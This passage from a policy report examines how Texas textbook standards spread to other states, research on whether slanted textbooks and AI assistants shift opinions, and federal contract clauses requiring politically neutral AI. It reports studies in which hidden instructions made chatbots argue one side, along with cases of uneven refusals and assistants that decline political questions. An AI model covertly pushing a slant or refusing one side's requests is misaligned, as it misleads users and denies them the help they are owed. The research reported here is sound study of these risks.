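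They also tested directly for spillovers. For each subject, they found a period in which only one of the two states revised its standards and both later adopted new textbooks. They listed the words that appeared in the revised standards but not in either state's old ones. The social studies list had about 250 words, including "abolitionist", "capitalism" and "Tuskegee". They then counted how often these words appeared in each state's old and new textbooks.

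The frequency of the new words rose by 16 per 1,000 words of text in the state that had revised its standards and by 2.3 per 1,000, about a seventh as much, in the other state. The results for reading and social studies were positive but noisy, and science showed no detectable spillover. The researchers suggest that science differed because California and many other states had adopted a shared set of science standards in 2013 and Texas had not.

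The researchers repeated the analysis with random words from the same state's standards for other subjects. Overall, these produced smaller effects than the real lists did. This makes it less likely that any school vocabulary would have given the same result, but it does not rule out a national change in how people teach a subject. If reading teachers everywhere had started to ask children to "brainstorm", the word would have spread to both states' books without Texas's influence. A third state with its own books would have made a useful comparison. The test counts words, so it cannot show whether a political slant spread too.

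The study has less evidence on omissions. The researchers found no passages on LGBTQ topics in the Texas books, and none in California's until after a 2011 law required the subject in social studies. California had never banned it. Publishers then wrote a section called "California Heroes", clearly meant for that state alone. The model predicts this for a topic that one state requires and another discourages, though publishers may also have avoided the subject because much of the country was uncomfortable with it before 2011.

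Even wording that crosses state lines may not reach many pupils. In a survey of more than 3,000 middle and high school history teachers in nine states, reported in the American Historical Association's *American Lesson Plan* (2024), 32 percent said they never use a textbook, 45 percent said they use one as a reference, and 16 percent said they expect pupils to read it regularly in class. The association calls the belief that a few large states steer the national curriculum a "persistent anachronism", partly because so many teachers rely on free online materials. *Results from the AHA Survey of US History Teachers* (Gentile, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) lists Texas among the states where teachers most disliked textbooks. The survey did not cover elementary schools or other subjects, where textbooks may matter more.

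Texas probably once had considerable influence over other states' textbooks and now has much less. Its remaining influence seems to be over ordinary content that nobody elsewhere objects to, and perhaps over the omission of some material. There is little evidence that its board can still get a contested passage into textbooks used in other states.

### Copying the policy instead of sharing the book

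A state can also influence others by example. Mark Chancey, the religious studies professor who criticised the 2026 Texas standards, told Schwartz that they provide "a model" for people with the same ideology in other states. Mandy Drogin, who supported the standards, said many states were watching and she hoped they would "follow suit".

A state of any size can set an example that others copy, and this kind of influence does not depend on a publisher's costs. In the early 2010s Louisiana began publishing ratings of maths and English textbooks. An association of state education chiefs has promoted the approach since 2017, and the American Historical Association reports that the chiefs' network now includes 13 states. When a state copies a policy, its own officials decide in public and can later reverse the decision, but a school that buys a book originally written for Texas may never learn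 where the wording came from.

If copying leads ten states to adopt the same rule, a publisher can also spread the cost of one edition across all of them, and fewer customers are left who might object to it.

### Which requirements should spread between AI assistants

The cost of a separate version depends heavily on which layer of the assistant is changed. A supplier can give every customer a different system prompt for little more than the cost of writing and checking it. Filters and connected documents are also fairly cheap to vary. Later training costs more because the developer has to prepare examples, train the model and test the result, and may have to repeat this work when it replaces the model. Initial training is so expensive that customers generally share the same base model.

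| What a buyer requires | Where the supplier would probably make the change | Will other buyers get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one state's curriculum or avoid certain topics | System prompt, filters, connected documents | Probably not |
| Treat matching requests from left and right alike | Later training, perhaps with a system prompt | Quite possibly, since few customers would object |
| Take one side on a disputed question | System prompt, or a separately trained version | Rarely |
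| Disclose how the developer trained and tested the model | Documents about the product | Yes, if the supplier publishes them |
| Allow the buyer to re-test, or users to appeal | The contract and the buyer's own procedures | Only if other buyers copy the terms |

Texas could therefore require an AI history tutor to present the state's disputed account of Muhammad. A supplier could comply by adding a paragraph to the Texas system prompt, leaving Ohio's tutor unchanged. In the textbook example, a separate edition made sense for the publisher only if it cost less than $8 million. A separate system prompt costs almost nothing, so even a slight risk of annoying other customers is enough reason for the supplier to limit the change to Texas.

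However, a model may keep reverting to behavior it learned in training despite its system prompt. The supplier must then either retrain the shared model or pay for a special one, so requirements that a prompt cannot satisfy are more likely to spread to other customers. As with textbooks, omissions deserve particular attention, because if a developer trains its general model to avoid a subject that one large buyer dislikes, customers elsewhere may mistake the silence for ordinary caution.

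Because versions of the same assistant differ, a small district cannot rely on a federal test. It can reuse the federal test questions and contract wording at little cost, but it still has to run the questions on its own version.

### Signs of spread since 2025

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which made truth-seeking and ideological neutrality conditions for federal purchases of LLMs. OpenAI published a method for measuring political bias in ChatGPT that October. Anthropic, which develops Claude, released its own test in November and made it available to anyone. Both companies tested models they sell to the general public, so other buyers could benefit from the work.

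The order may have encouraged them, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be politically even-handed since early 2024, more than a year before the order. Both companies also sell to people of all political views, and would have had reason to worry about bias anyway.

Special versions for government don't establish a link either. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 and Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for national security agencies that June, both before the order. The companies designed them mainly for work with sensitive or classified information. But these versions show that developers will make a separate product for a government customer that is important enough, which makes it easier to confine a political requirement to that customer.

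None of this shows that federal contract terms have changed the assistants other people use. In a better test, similar to the textbook study, researchers could ask a developer's government and public versions the same political questions before and after a new term took effect. If only the government version changed, that would suggest a separate edition. If both changed together, a spillover would be more plausible, although an ordinary model update could produce the same pattern.

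### When buyers want different things

California had rules for buying generative AI before the federal neutrality order. In 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered purchasing guidelines to cover safety, privacy and algorithmic discrimination, in which automated systems treat people worse because of traits such as race or sex. Under the guidelines the state issued in 2024, bidders disclose whether their products include generative AI, and agencies assess the risks before they buy.

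Trump's order, by contrast, names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that can distort a model's answers, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. A supplier that adjusts a model to reduce stereotypes might therefore present that work as a safeguard when selling to California but have to defend it when selling to the federal government. It could usually satisfy both, because nothing in the federal order requires an assistant to discriminate, and a system prompt can handle many differences in what customers want. The conflict becomes serious if one government demands a change to the shared model that another forbids.

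Disclosure rules are easier to reconcile because a supplier can usually give each government the documents it wants. OMB has told agencies to ask about changes that suppliers made to satisfy other governments. Yee's 2010 California bill had a similar purpose, which was to find out what textbook publishers had changed for Texas.

The federal government has also challenged state AI rules more directly. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court, and the department formed it in January 2026. The same order called for a federal law that would override many state rules, but not those on what state governments themselves buy and use.

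That exception reflects a wider principle that American courts generally give a state more freedom when it spends its own money than when it regulates private business. But federal law can limit that freedom. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, and Congress soon passed its own sanctions. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law in 2000 because it interfered with the federal one. A state's conditions for buying AI could fail in the same way if Congress passed a law that conflicted with them.

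## Whether slanted books and assistants change opinions

Strict requirements on slant cost money and can leave a buyer with fewer suppliers, so they make sense only if slanted material changes what people think or do. The best evidence on lasting effects comes from research on new textbooks in China. The evidence on AI comes mostly from short experiments with adults.

### China's new politics textbooks

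Between 2004 and 2010, China replaced the politics textbooks in its senior high schools. The education ministry said openly that it wanted schooling to give pupils "a correct worldview". The new books emphasised the rule of law, China's "socialist democracy" and its departures from a free-market economy.

Provinces switched in different years, and each switch applied only to pupils entering high school. Two pupils in the same province, born a year apart, could therefore take different courses for all three years. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this difference in *Curriculum and ideology* to isolate the effect of the books. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in attitudes between neighbouring year groups in a province that switched and subtracts the change between the same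 year groups in provinces that did not. The subtraction removes the effect of events that would affect both sets of provinces, such as a national scandal or an economic boom.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of both unconstrained democracy and free markets. These shifts were around 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to between the 54th and 58th percentile. The researchers estimated that, on the median question, the books persuaded 8 percent of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's view.

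The books had no statistically significant effect on national identity or views of ethnic minorities, and support for protecting the environment shifted slightly against the government's aims. Students bought fewer stocks and bonds, but their political activity did not clearly change.

Richer provinces tended to switch first, so the order was not random. But any other cause would have to affect one year group and not the one above it, in the same year that each province changed its books. Attitudes barely changed before the switch. Trust in banks, foreign investors and charities stayed the same, so the books had not made students more trusting in general. The survey's weakness is that only 18.6 percent of the invited students took it. When the researchers persuaded 347 of the others to fill in a paper version, eight of 12 measures moved in the same direction as in the original survey.

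American textbooks probably have less influence than the Chinese ones did. Chinese pupils memorise theirs for the university entrance exam, whereas about a third of the American history teachers in the survey described earlier never use a textbook. On the other hand, Peking University students have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which may make them harder to persuade than other students. The effects had also lasted, in some cases for four years after the students left school.

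### Approved textbooks in Texas

In Texas, researchers applied the same method to test scores. The state introduced new social studies standards in 2011, but approved textbooks for them did not reach classrooms until 2015–16. The researchers compared eight school years of eighth-grade results in 392 districts that bought an approved book with those in 206 districts that never did.

The approved books had no detectable effect on districts' average scores. The estimated change was −0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.09. District averages vary much less than individual pupils' scores, so even the ends of that range equal less than 4 percent of a standard deviation of individual pupils' scores.

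This weakens the argument that state approval raises achievement, but it is little evidence about the effect of slant, because the researchers measured what pupils knew and did not ask for their opinions. A pupil can learn the same dates from a book that admires Andrew Carnegie as from one that does not. All the districts taught to the same standards, so the comparison cannot show the effect of different standards.

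### Assistants told to take a side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 American adults a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some people and conservative for others, while a third group got a neutral version. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed their plans with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by an average of 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.

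In the other task, people asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They again often moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party's position. But on the two subjects that liberals usually favour, the neutral version also moved people of both parties in the liberal direction. A change of opinion therefore doesn't prove that an assistant is slanted, because people can also change their minds when they learn about something new.

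Just over half of the people given a biased version recognised the bias. Their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who had not noticed it, although the sample was too small to rule out that recognising the bias offers some protection. The versions used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different things, such as citizens' safety or a more equitable society. A reviewer who checked only whether each statement was true could miss this kind of slant.

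Two larger studies appeared in the journals Science and Nature in December 2025. The Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments with 19 models and about 77,000 responses from British adults. In each conversation, the researchers told the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points.

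The same experiments illustrate how much an update can matter. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version did, and it also made more inaccurate claims.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the Nature study by Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than a political advertisement usually achieves. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Most people had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, but had thought less about psychedelics. Pupils have given little thought to many of the subjects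 they study, so the larger figure may be more relevant to schools.

Participants in the Nature study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but a pupil with a biased AI tutor would get no such warning.

### Writing assistants

Many officials use assistants to draft documents, and an assistant can influence a writer without debating them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

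A larger study from the same research group came out in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty in two experiments. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

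Opinions changed even among people who used none of the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of 1,290 writing sessions, offers a possible reason. An assistant critical of social media kept suggesting topics such as addiction and bullying, while a favourable one suggested global connections, and the topics people wrote about shifted too. A writer who rejects a sentence about bullying may still decide that the essay needs a paragraph on it. Similarly, an official who drafts a report with a slanted assistant could adopt its choice of topics without copying any of its text.

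### A slant that nobody asked for

In all of these AI experiments, the researchers added the bias deliberately. Few school districts would knowingly buy such a product. They are more likely to get an assistant that picked up a slight lean in training.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, came closest to testing that situation. They had 1,912 American adults read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers told to write as a historian and teacher, with no political instructions. The AI summaries were factually accurate. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

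On a five-point scale where 5 means extremely liberal, the GPT-4o readers averaged 3.57 and the Wikipedia readers 3.47. The difference is 0.14 standard deviations, so the average GPT-4o reader was more liberal than about 56% of the Wikipedia readers. When the researchers told the model to write from a liberal point of view, the difference doubled to 0.21 points. Conservative summaries moved readers 0.11 points the other way, but mainly those who were already conservative.

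The experiment was large and the researchers had registered their plan in advance, but it covered only two events, both protests, and one model that OpenAI has since replaced. When they divided the readers by political ideology, the effect of the default summaries was too small to detect in any one group. Wikipedia may also have a slant. The result shows only that two accurate accounts can leave people with different opinions, not which account was fairer.

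### From one session to years of use

Much of the effect of a single conversation wears off within a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the Nature study at roughly one-third. If the effect of the default slant in the history experiment faded at the same rate, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain.

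But a pupil may use the assistant again the next day. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the effects "are modest but could compound" with frequent use. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some support for this. People in the study repeatedly judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased AI's answer. Over time, they became more biased themselves. Political opinions may be harder to shift, however, because people tend to hold them more firmly than judgements about a set of faces.

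The Chinese textbook study is better evidence about years of exposure, and it suggests that the effects do not simply add up. Three years of lessons moved attitudes by about as much as two short GPT-4o summaries did. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the history experiment tested people immediately, on the subject they had just read about, while the Chinese survey measured general attitudes up to four years later. Still, if each lesson had added a lasting 0.14 standard deviations, the Chinese students' attitudes would have changed far more than they did.

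Unlike a textbook, an assistant also adapts to its user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models shift towards a user's stated political ideology. Over several years, an assistant might therefore push pupils from liberal and conservative homes further apart, and a survey of the class's average opinion would not detect this.

All the AI experiments on political opinions described here used adults. Children know less about politics and may be easier to influence. Students whose teacher has told them to use the product may be easier to influence too. But a pupil who mostly asks for help with algebra will see very little political content, and will hear other views from parents, teachers and friends.

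The evidence that warning labels work is poor, though they would be cheap. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Scientific American that his team had warned people both before and after they wrote, "and nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports more success with a warning that the model was biased against the participant's own party. But the model in that experiment was arguing against misconceptions, so people who saw the warning held on to more of their mistaken beliefs. If a school tells pupils that its tutor leans left, conservative pupils may also stop believing its accurate answers.

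### How large an effect to expect

The evidence suggests that an ordinary purchased assistant with a slight default slant shifts opinions on the subject a person has just read about by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. That is the effect right after use, and it is probably smaller a month later. A teacher would not notice it in one pupil, but it could matter more across a state. If pupils were evenly divided on an issue, a lasting shift of 0.05 standard deviations would change the split to roughly 52–48.

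A deliberate slant can have several times the effect of a default one, and a supplier or public body can introduce it with a few lines in the system prompt. That justifies strict rules about who may write those instructions and who may read them. The smaller effect of a default slant justifies regular testing, but paying for a specially trained model would be hard to defend on this evidence alone.

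These estimates rest on little direct evidence about public purchases. None of the AI experiments followed pupils who used an AI tutor for a school year, or tracked the decisions of officials who used an assistant at work. None tested what happens when an assistant refuses to discuss a subject. A school district could provide some of this evidence by giving an AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of its schools a year before the rest, asking pupils in both groups the same questions, and comparing their answers.

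## How neutrality is written into contracts

A public body that wants to keep political slant out of an AI assistant has to define slant in terms that a supplier can follow and an official can check. Asking for a "neutral" assistant is not enough, because the word has at least five meanings and an answer can be neutral in one sense and biased in another.

### Five things "neutral" can mean

"Neutral" can mean that the assistant gets the facts right, whichever party they suit, or that it gives equally good help with matching requests from opposing sides. A buyer might instead want an assistant that presents several views fairly, or one that stays silent on contested questions. The word can also mean that the developer did not design the product to favour a side.

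Suppose a pupil asks her school's assistant for three things. She first asks whether humans are the main cause of recent climate change. The science is settled that they are, though many Republican politicians dispute it. She then asks whether abortion is wrong. Finally, she asks for a school debate essay in favour of banning handguns, with no counter-arguments.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Do humans cause climate change? | Is abortion wrong? | Write a one-sided essay for a handgun ban |
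|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on facts | Yes, with the evidence | Gets the law and the medicine right, but cannot settle the question | Writes it without false statistics |
| Even treatment | Answers as plainly as it would on a fact that Democrats dislike | Helps both sides equally well | Writes it, and would write an equally good one against a ban |
| Several views | Gives the scientific answer and mentions that some people reject it | Sets out the main positions | Adds the other side, or offers to |
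| Silence | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| No partisan design | Any answer passes if nobody built in a preference | The same | The same |

Being accurate is enough for an assistant to answer the climate question, but it helps little with abortion. The assistant can tell the pupil what the law allows, but facts can't settle whether a fetus has a right to life.

Even treatment is easiest to check with the essay, because the buyer can ask for the opposite essay and compare the two. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which follows a scoring guide from Anthropic, uses an AI judge to compare such pairs and to rate how far each answer complies with the request and how heavily it hedges. If the essay against a ban has three caveats and the essay for it has none, the assistant has favoured one side even though it wrote both. But on the climate question, a demand for equal help can conflict with accuracy.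 A pupil who wants proof that humans play no part in climate change should not get an equally confident answer.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study in which AI judges rated encyclopedia articles, gives a fuller definition of fair presentation, in eight parts. For instance, a neutral article gives all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and avoids exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as facts. "Proportionally" matters most here, because it lets an article on climate change mention the doubters without giving them half the space. The study also repeated the ratings without the definition on 100 pairs of articles, and about 86 percent of the ratings did not change. The AI judges evidently already applied a similar standard of neutrality, which is convenient for testing but doesn't show that voters share it.

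An assistant can fail its users by declining political questions, though silence probably looks safest to a cautious official. One that declines questions about climate change withholds facts, and another that won't discuss abortion at all may leave a user ignorant of the law in her own state. Declining only the questions that one party likes to ask is also a form of bias.

Of these meanings, only freedom from partisan design concerns the developer's conduct rather than the model's answers. In the history experiment described earlier, GPT-4o's summaries moved readers slightly to the left, although the researchers had given it no political instructions. The model could still count as neutral by this standard.

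### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no assistant can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. Part of its case is philosophical. An assistant that tries to be neutral still endorses certain values, such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks highly. Taking a moderate position doesn't make it neutral, because a moderate position on abortion, for example, is still a position. Saying nothing doesn't either, since inaction tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's real intentions are hidden.

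People write the text that a model learns from and rate its sample answers, and their own leanings affect both. Answers also vary by chance, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular pupil a slanted answer.

The paper's conclusion is fairly practical. Neutrality can be a matter of degree, an idea it takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and developers can approximate it in eight ways:

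- refuse the question
- avoid it by supplying related information
- present all reasonable views
- label a slanted answer as slanted
- give the same answer whoever asks
- mirror the user's own politics
- publish the system's known biases
- let people choose among assistants with different leanings

Each approach to neutrality has drawbacks. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, an assistant could avoid taking a position by stating that schools currently get 30 percent, but the user might take that as an endorsement of the figure. Presenting every reasonable view makes answers long, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable.

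Some of these methods suit a private customer better than a public body. An assistant that mirrors its user's political views would give pupils from liberal and conservative homes different answers in the same school's name. Offering a choice of assistants does not help pupils whose district allows only one.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which methods models used, and thought questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should get a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 65 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69 percent of the time and avoided the question another 17 percent. Both models are now old, and the researchers chose the "right" method themselves. Still, the results illustrate that any assistant, including a newer one, must decide whether a question is contested before it can balance the answer, and treating a human right as contested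 is already a political judgement.

The best reply to the impossibility argument is that it applies only to the most demanding kind of neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes how the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was hopeless, because institutions such as schools inevitably shape what people believe. A contract can forbid a supplier from trying to favour one side, or require it to apply the same rule to both sides' requests, without promising equal effects. Fisher and colleagues themselves accept that one limited form of neutrality may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance. This form requires only that the reasons for a political principle do not assume that one way of life is better than another.

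*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes a standard that researchers can measure with a survey. They ask people for their position on an issue and whether they approve of the assistant's answer. An answer is neutral if people on both sides approve of it. The study found that people who strongly disagree about an issue often agree on what makes a good answer to a question about it. If so, a neutral answer does not have to be a midpoint between the parties, and the objection that the midpoint is itself a position becomes much weaker.

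This standard works well for the abortion question but badly for climate change, where people who reject the science may dislike an accurate answer and a vague one might please everybody. A contract that relied on approval would need a separate rule for questions of fact. Fisher and colleagues are right that no supplier can deliver complete neutrality, but a buyer can still require a particular kind if the contract specifies which.

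### The executive order: a ban on intended slant

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, July 2025), sets two conditions, called the Unbiased AI Principles, for federal purchases of LLMs.

Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

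The ideological neutrality principle has two sentences. The first requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" whose answers are not slanted towards an ideological dogma, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the example. The second forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

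The administration reasoned that Americans of all ages will learn and get information from AI, so a social agenda built into a model can distort what they learn. Besides the altered pictures of historical figures mentioned earlier, the order cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Another model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The altered pictures were inaccurate and the refusal was uneven treatment, so people of any politics could object to both. The order states that government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but that when it spends its own money, it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

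But the order also takes sides. It counts unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI, and researchers can test some claims about them. A supplier could reasonably wonder whether an accurate summary of studies on racial bias in hiring would count as truth-seeking or as dogma.

The exception for judgments that a user prompts covers the handgun essay, because the pupil asked for a one-sided argument. More surprisingly, the order also exempts judgments that a user can readily see. It instructs OMB to let suppliers meet the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt. A supplier that instructed its assistant to oppose abortion would break the ban if it hid the instruction, but might not if it showed it to every user. The ban on encoding such judgments therefore applies mainly to hidden ones. The sentence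 requiring "neutral, nonpartisan tools" has no such exception, and the order doesn't explain how that sentence fits with the ban.

An agency would also have trouble proving a violation. It would need evidence that the developer encoded a judgment intentionally, such as training instructions or internal messages, which the developer holds. If a model leans left only because of the text it learned from, the developer has not encoded that judgment intentionally.

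### The OMB memorandum: who must comply, and until when

OMB turned the order into purchasing instructions on December 11, 2025, in the memorandum introduced earlier, M-26-04. The memorandum restates both principles almost word for word but omits the reference to DEI.

The memorandum applies to executive and military departments, independent establishments in the executive branch and wholly owned government corporations. It does not apply to states or school districts, though they can copy it. It covers every LLM an agency buys, however the agency plans to use or modify it. Models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence are exempt, but the agency should still check them against the principles before using them. An agency that builds its own LLM must consider whether to apply the requirements to it. AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administrative work is also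 exempt.

National security systems, such as those for intelligence work or the command of troops, are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The exemption depends on the system rather than the department, so the Pentagon's ordinary office software is not exempt.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for staff to report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to buy models that follow the principles, but without OMB's instructions on how to do it.

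### The Energy Department: a promise about default behaviour

The Energy Department issued a contract clause on May 8, 2026 to carry out the OMB memorandum. Paragraph (a) restates the principles as duties for the contractor. The system must be "oriented toward" factual, grounded and accurate answers, which is weaker than the order's requirement that it be truthful. The neutrality duty is that the assistant's default behaviour must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint.

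Paragraph (c)(1) is more specific. The contractor promises to ensure that, unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, default responses "do not promote or disadvantage" any party, ideology or viewpoint. It also promises not to intentionally embed partisan framing in answers to general questions.

These terms concern how the assistant behaves, so even an accidental bias can breach them, and the department doesn't have to prove what the developer intended. It can question the assistant and look for a pattern in the answers, for example with a paired-prompt test, which compares the responses to matching requests from opposing sides.

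The handgun essay is again acceptable because the user asked for it. On abortion, the assistant could set out the main positions or decline to answer, since neither response promotes a side. A buyer that wants the positions set out would have to require that in the contract.

Climate change is the hard case because an accurate answer puts the view that humans play no part in it at a disadvantage. Paragraph (a) requires accuracy and paragraph (c)(1) appears to protect every viewpoint, but the clause does not establish which prevails. A sensible official would read the two together and accept the accurate answer, but a hostile one could cite (c)(1) against it. Adding a sentence stating that an accurate statement of fact never counts as favouring a side would prevent this, although people would still argue about which facts are settled.

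The paragraphs also differ in how strict they are. Paragraph (a) prohibits a systematic slant, which takes a pattern of answers to establish. Paragraph (c)(1) omits "systematically", so a single slanted answer might be a breach. Since a model's answers vary, no supplier can honestly guarantee that every response will be free of slant, so paragraph (c)(1) should include "systematically" too.

The clause covers contracts in which AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. For now it leaves out management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. The department wants more time to work out how the policy should apply to research.

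### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's wording could reach more suppliers than the Energy Department's, because other agencies buy through GSA's contracts. GSA produced three versions in 2026.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on March 6 and required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that an AI system followed both principles. Like the order but unlike OMB, it named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma. It banned intentionally encoding partisan judgments but left out the order's exception for judgments that the user prompts or can see. Under a strict reading, even the handgun essay might have been a risk. A supplier could argue that an assistant following a pupil's instructions doesn't express the supplier's own judgment, but with the exception it wouldn't have needed to.

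The March draft also prohibited refusals based on the supplier's "discretionary policies", although it did not require anyone to retrain a model. A filter that blocked every question about abortion could have violated this term. In that case, the supplier's assistant would have had to answer such questions neutrally instead of refusing them.

On June 17 GSA published a second draft and invited comments in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). This draft dropped the ban on discretionary refusals and the reference to DEI. But *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) identified neutrality as the one area where GSA had become stricter. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, and the draft no longer mentioned commercial efforts.

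The June draft also listed ways a contractor might introduce a partisan judgment. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the list, which includes the selection of training data, fine-tuning (a form of later training), system prompts and the documents a model retrieves passages from. With this list, a contractor could no longer argue that the ban applied only to the system prompt. But many contractors control only some of these things, and the June draft still required them to promise a neutral result.

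Industry objected to this mismatch in particular. GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider to the rule for models it does not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, wrote that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts, which would have restored something close to the March wording.

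GSA went further than that. As Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported, the final clause omits most of the principles' wording, including the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer requests for "factual information or analysis" and to "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The clause also requires them to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. (Read literally, this last duty falls on the contractor and not on the model, and the words "reasonable efforts" do not soften it. GSA presumably meant the model.)

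| Text | Strength of the supplier's duty | What it covers on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Order (July 2025) and OMB memorandum (December 2025) | Absolute, through the contracts that agencies write | Manipulated responses and intentional encoding, unless the user prompts or can see the judgment |
| Energy Department clause (May 2026) | "Ensure" | Default responses that favour or disfavour any side |
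| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts to ensure" | Manipulated responses and intentional encoding; DEI as the example |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" | The same, with a list of methods and no mention of DEI |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" | Accuracy and objectivity on requests for facts or analysis |

The October duty covers the climate question well, because the pupil is asking for a fact. It barely applies to the abortion question. If an assistant told every pupil that abortion is murder, or that only bigots oppose it, an agency would have to argue that the assistant lacked "objectivity" in responding to a request for "analysis". For the handgun essay, the duty requires only that the facts be right.

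The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It is a class deviation, which means GSA departs from its regulations for a whole category of contracts before it completes a formal rule. A public comment period will follow, so the wording could change again. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot or another product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply to tools that contractors use only internally.

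### Agencies still have to buy neutral models

GSA's retreat changed what suppliers promise in GSA's contracts, but the president and OMB still require agencies to buy only models that follow the principles and to write compliance into their contracts. If an agency relied on the October clause alone, its supplier would have promised reasonable efforts at accuracy, but the agency would still be responsible for ideological neutrality. It would probably need to add its own term, such as the Energy Department's.

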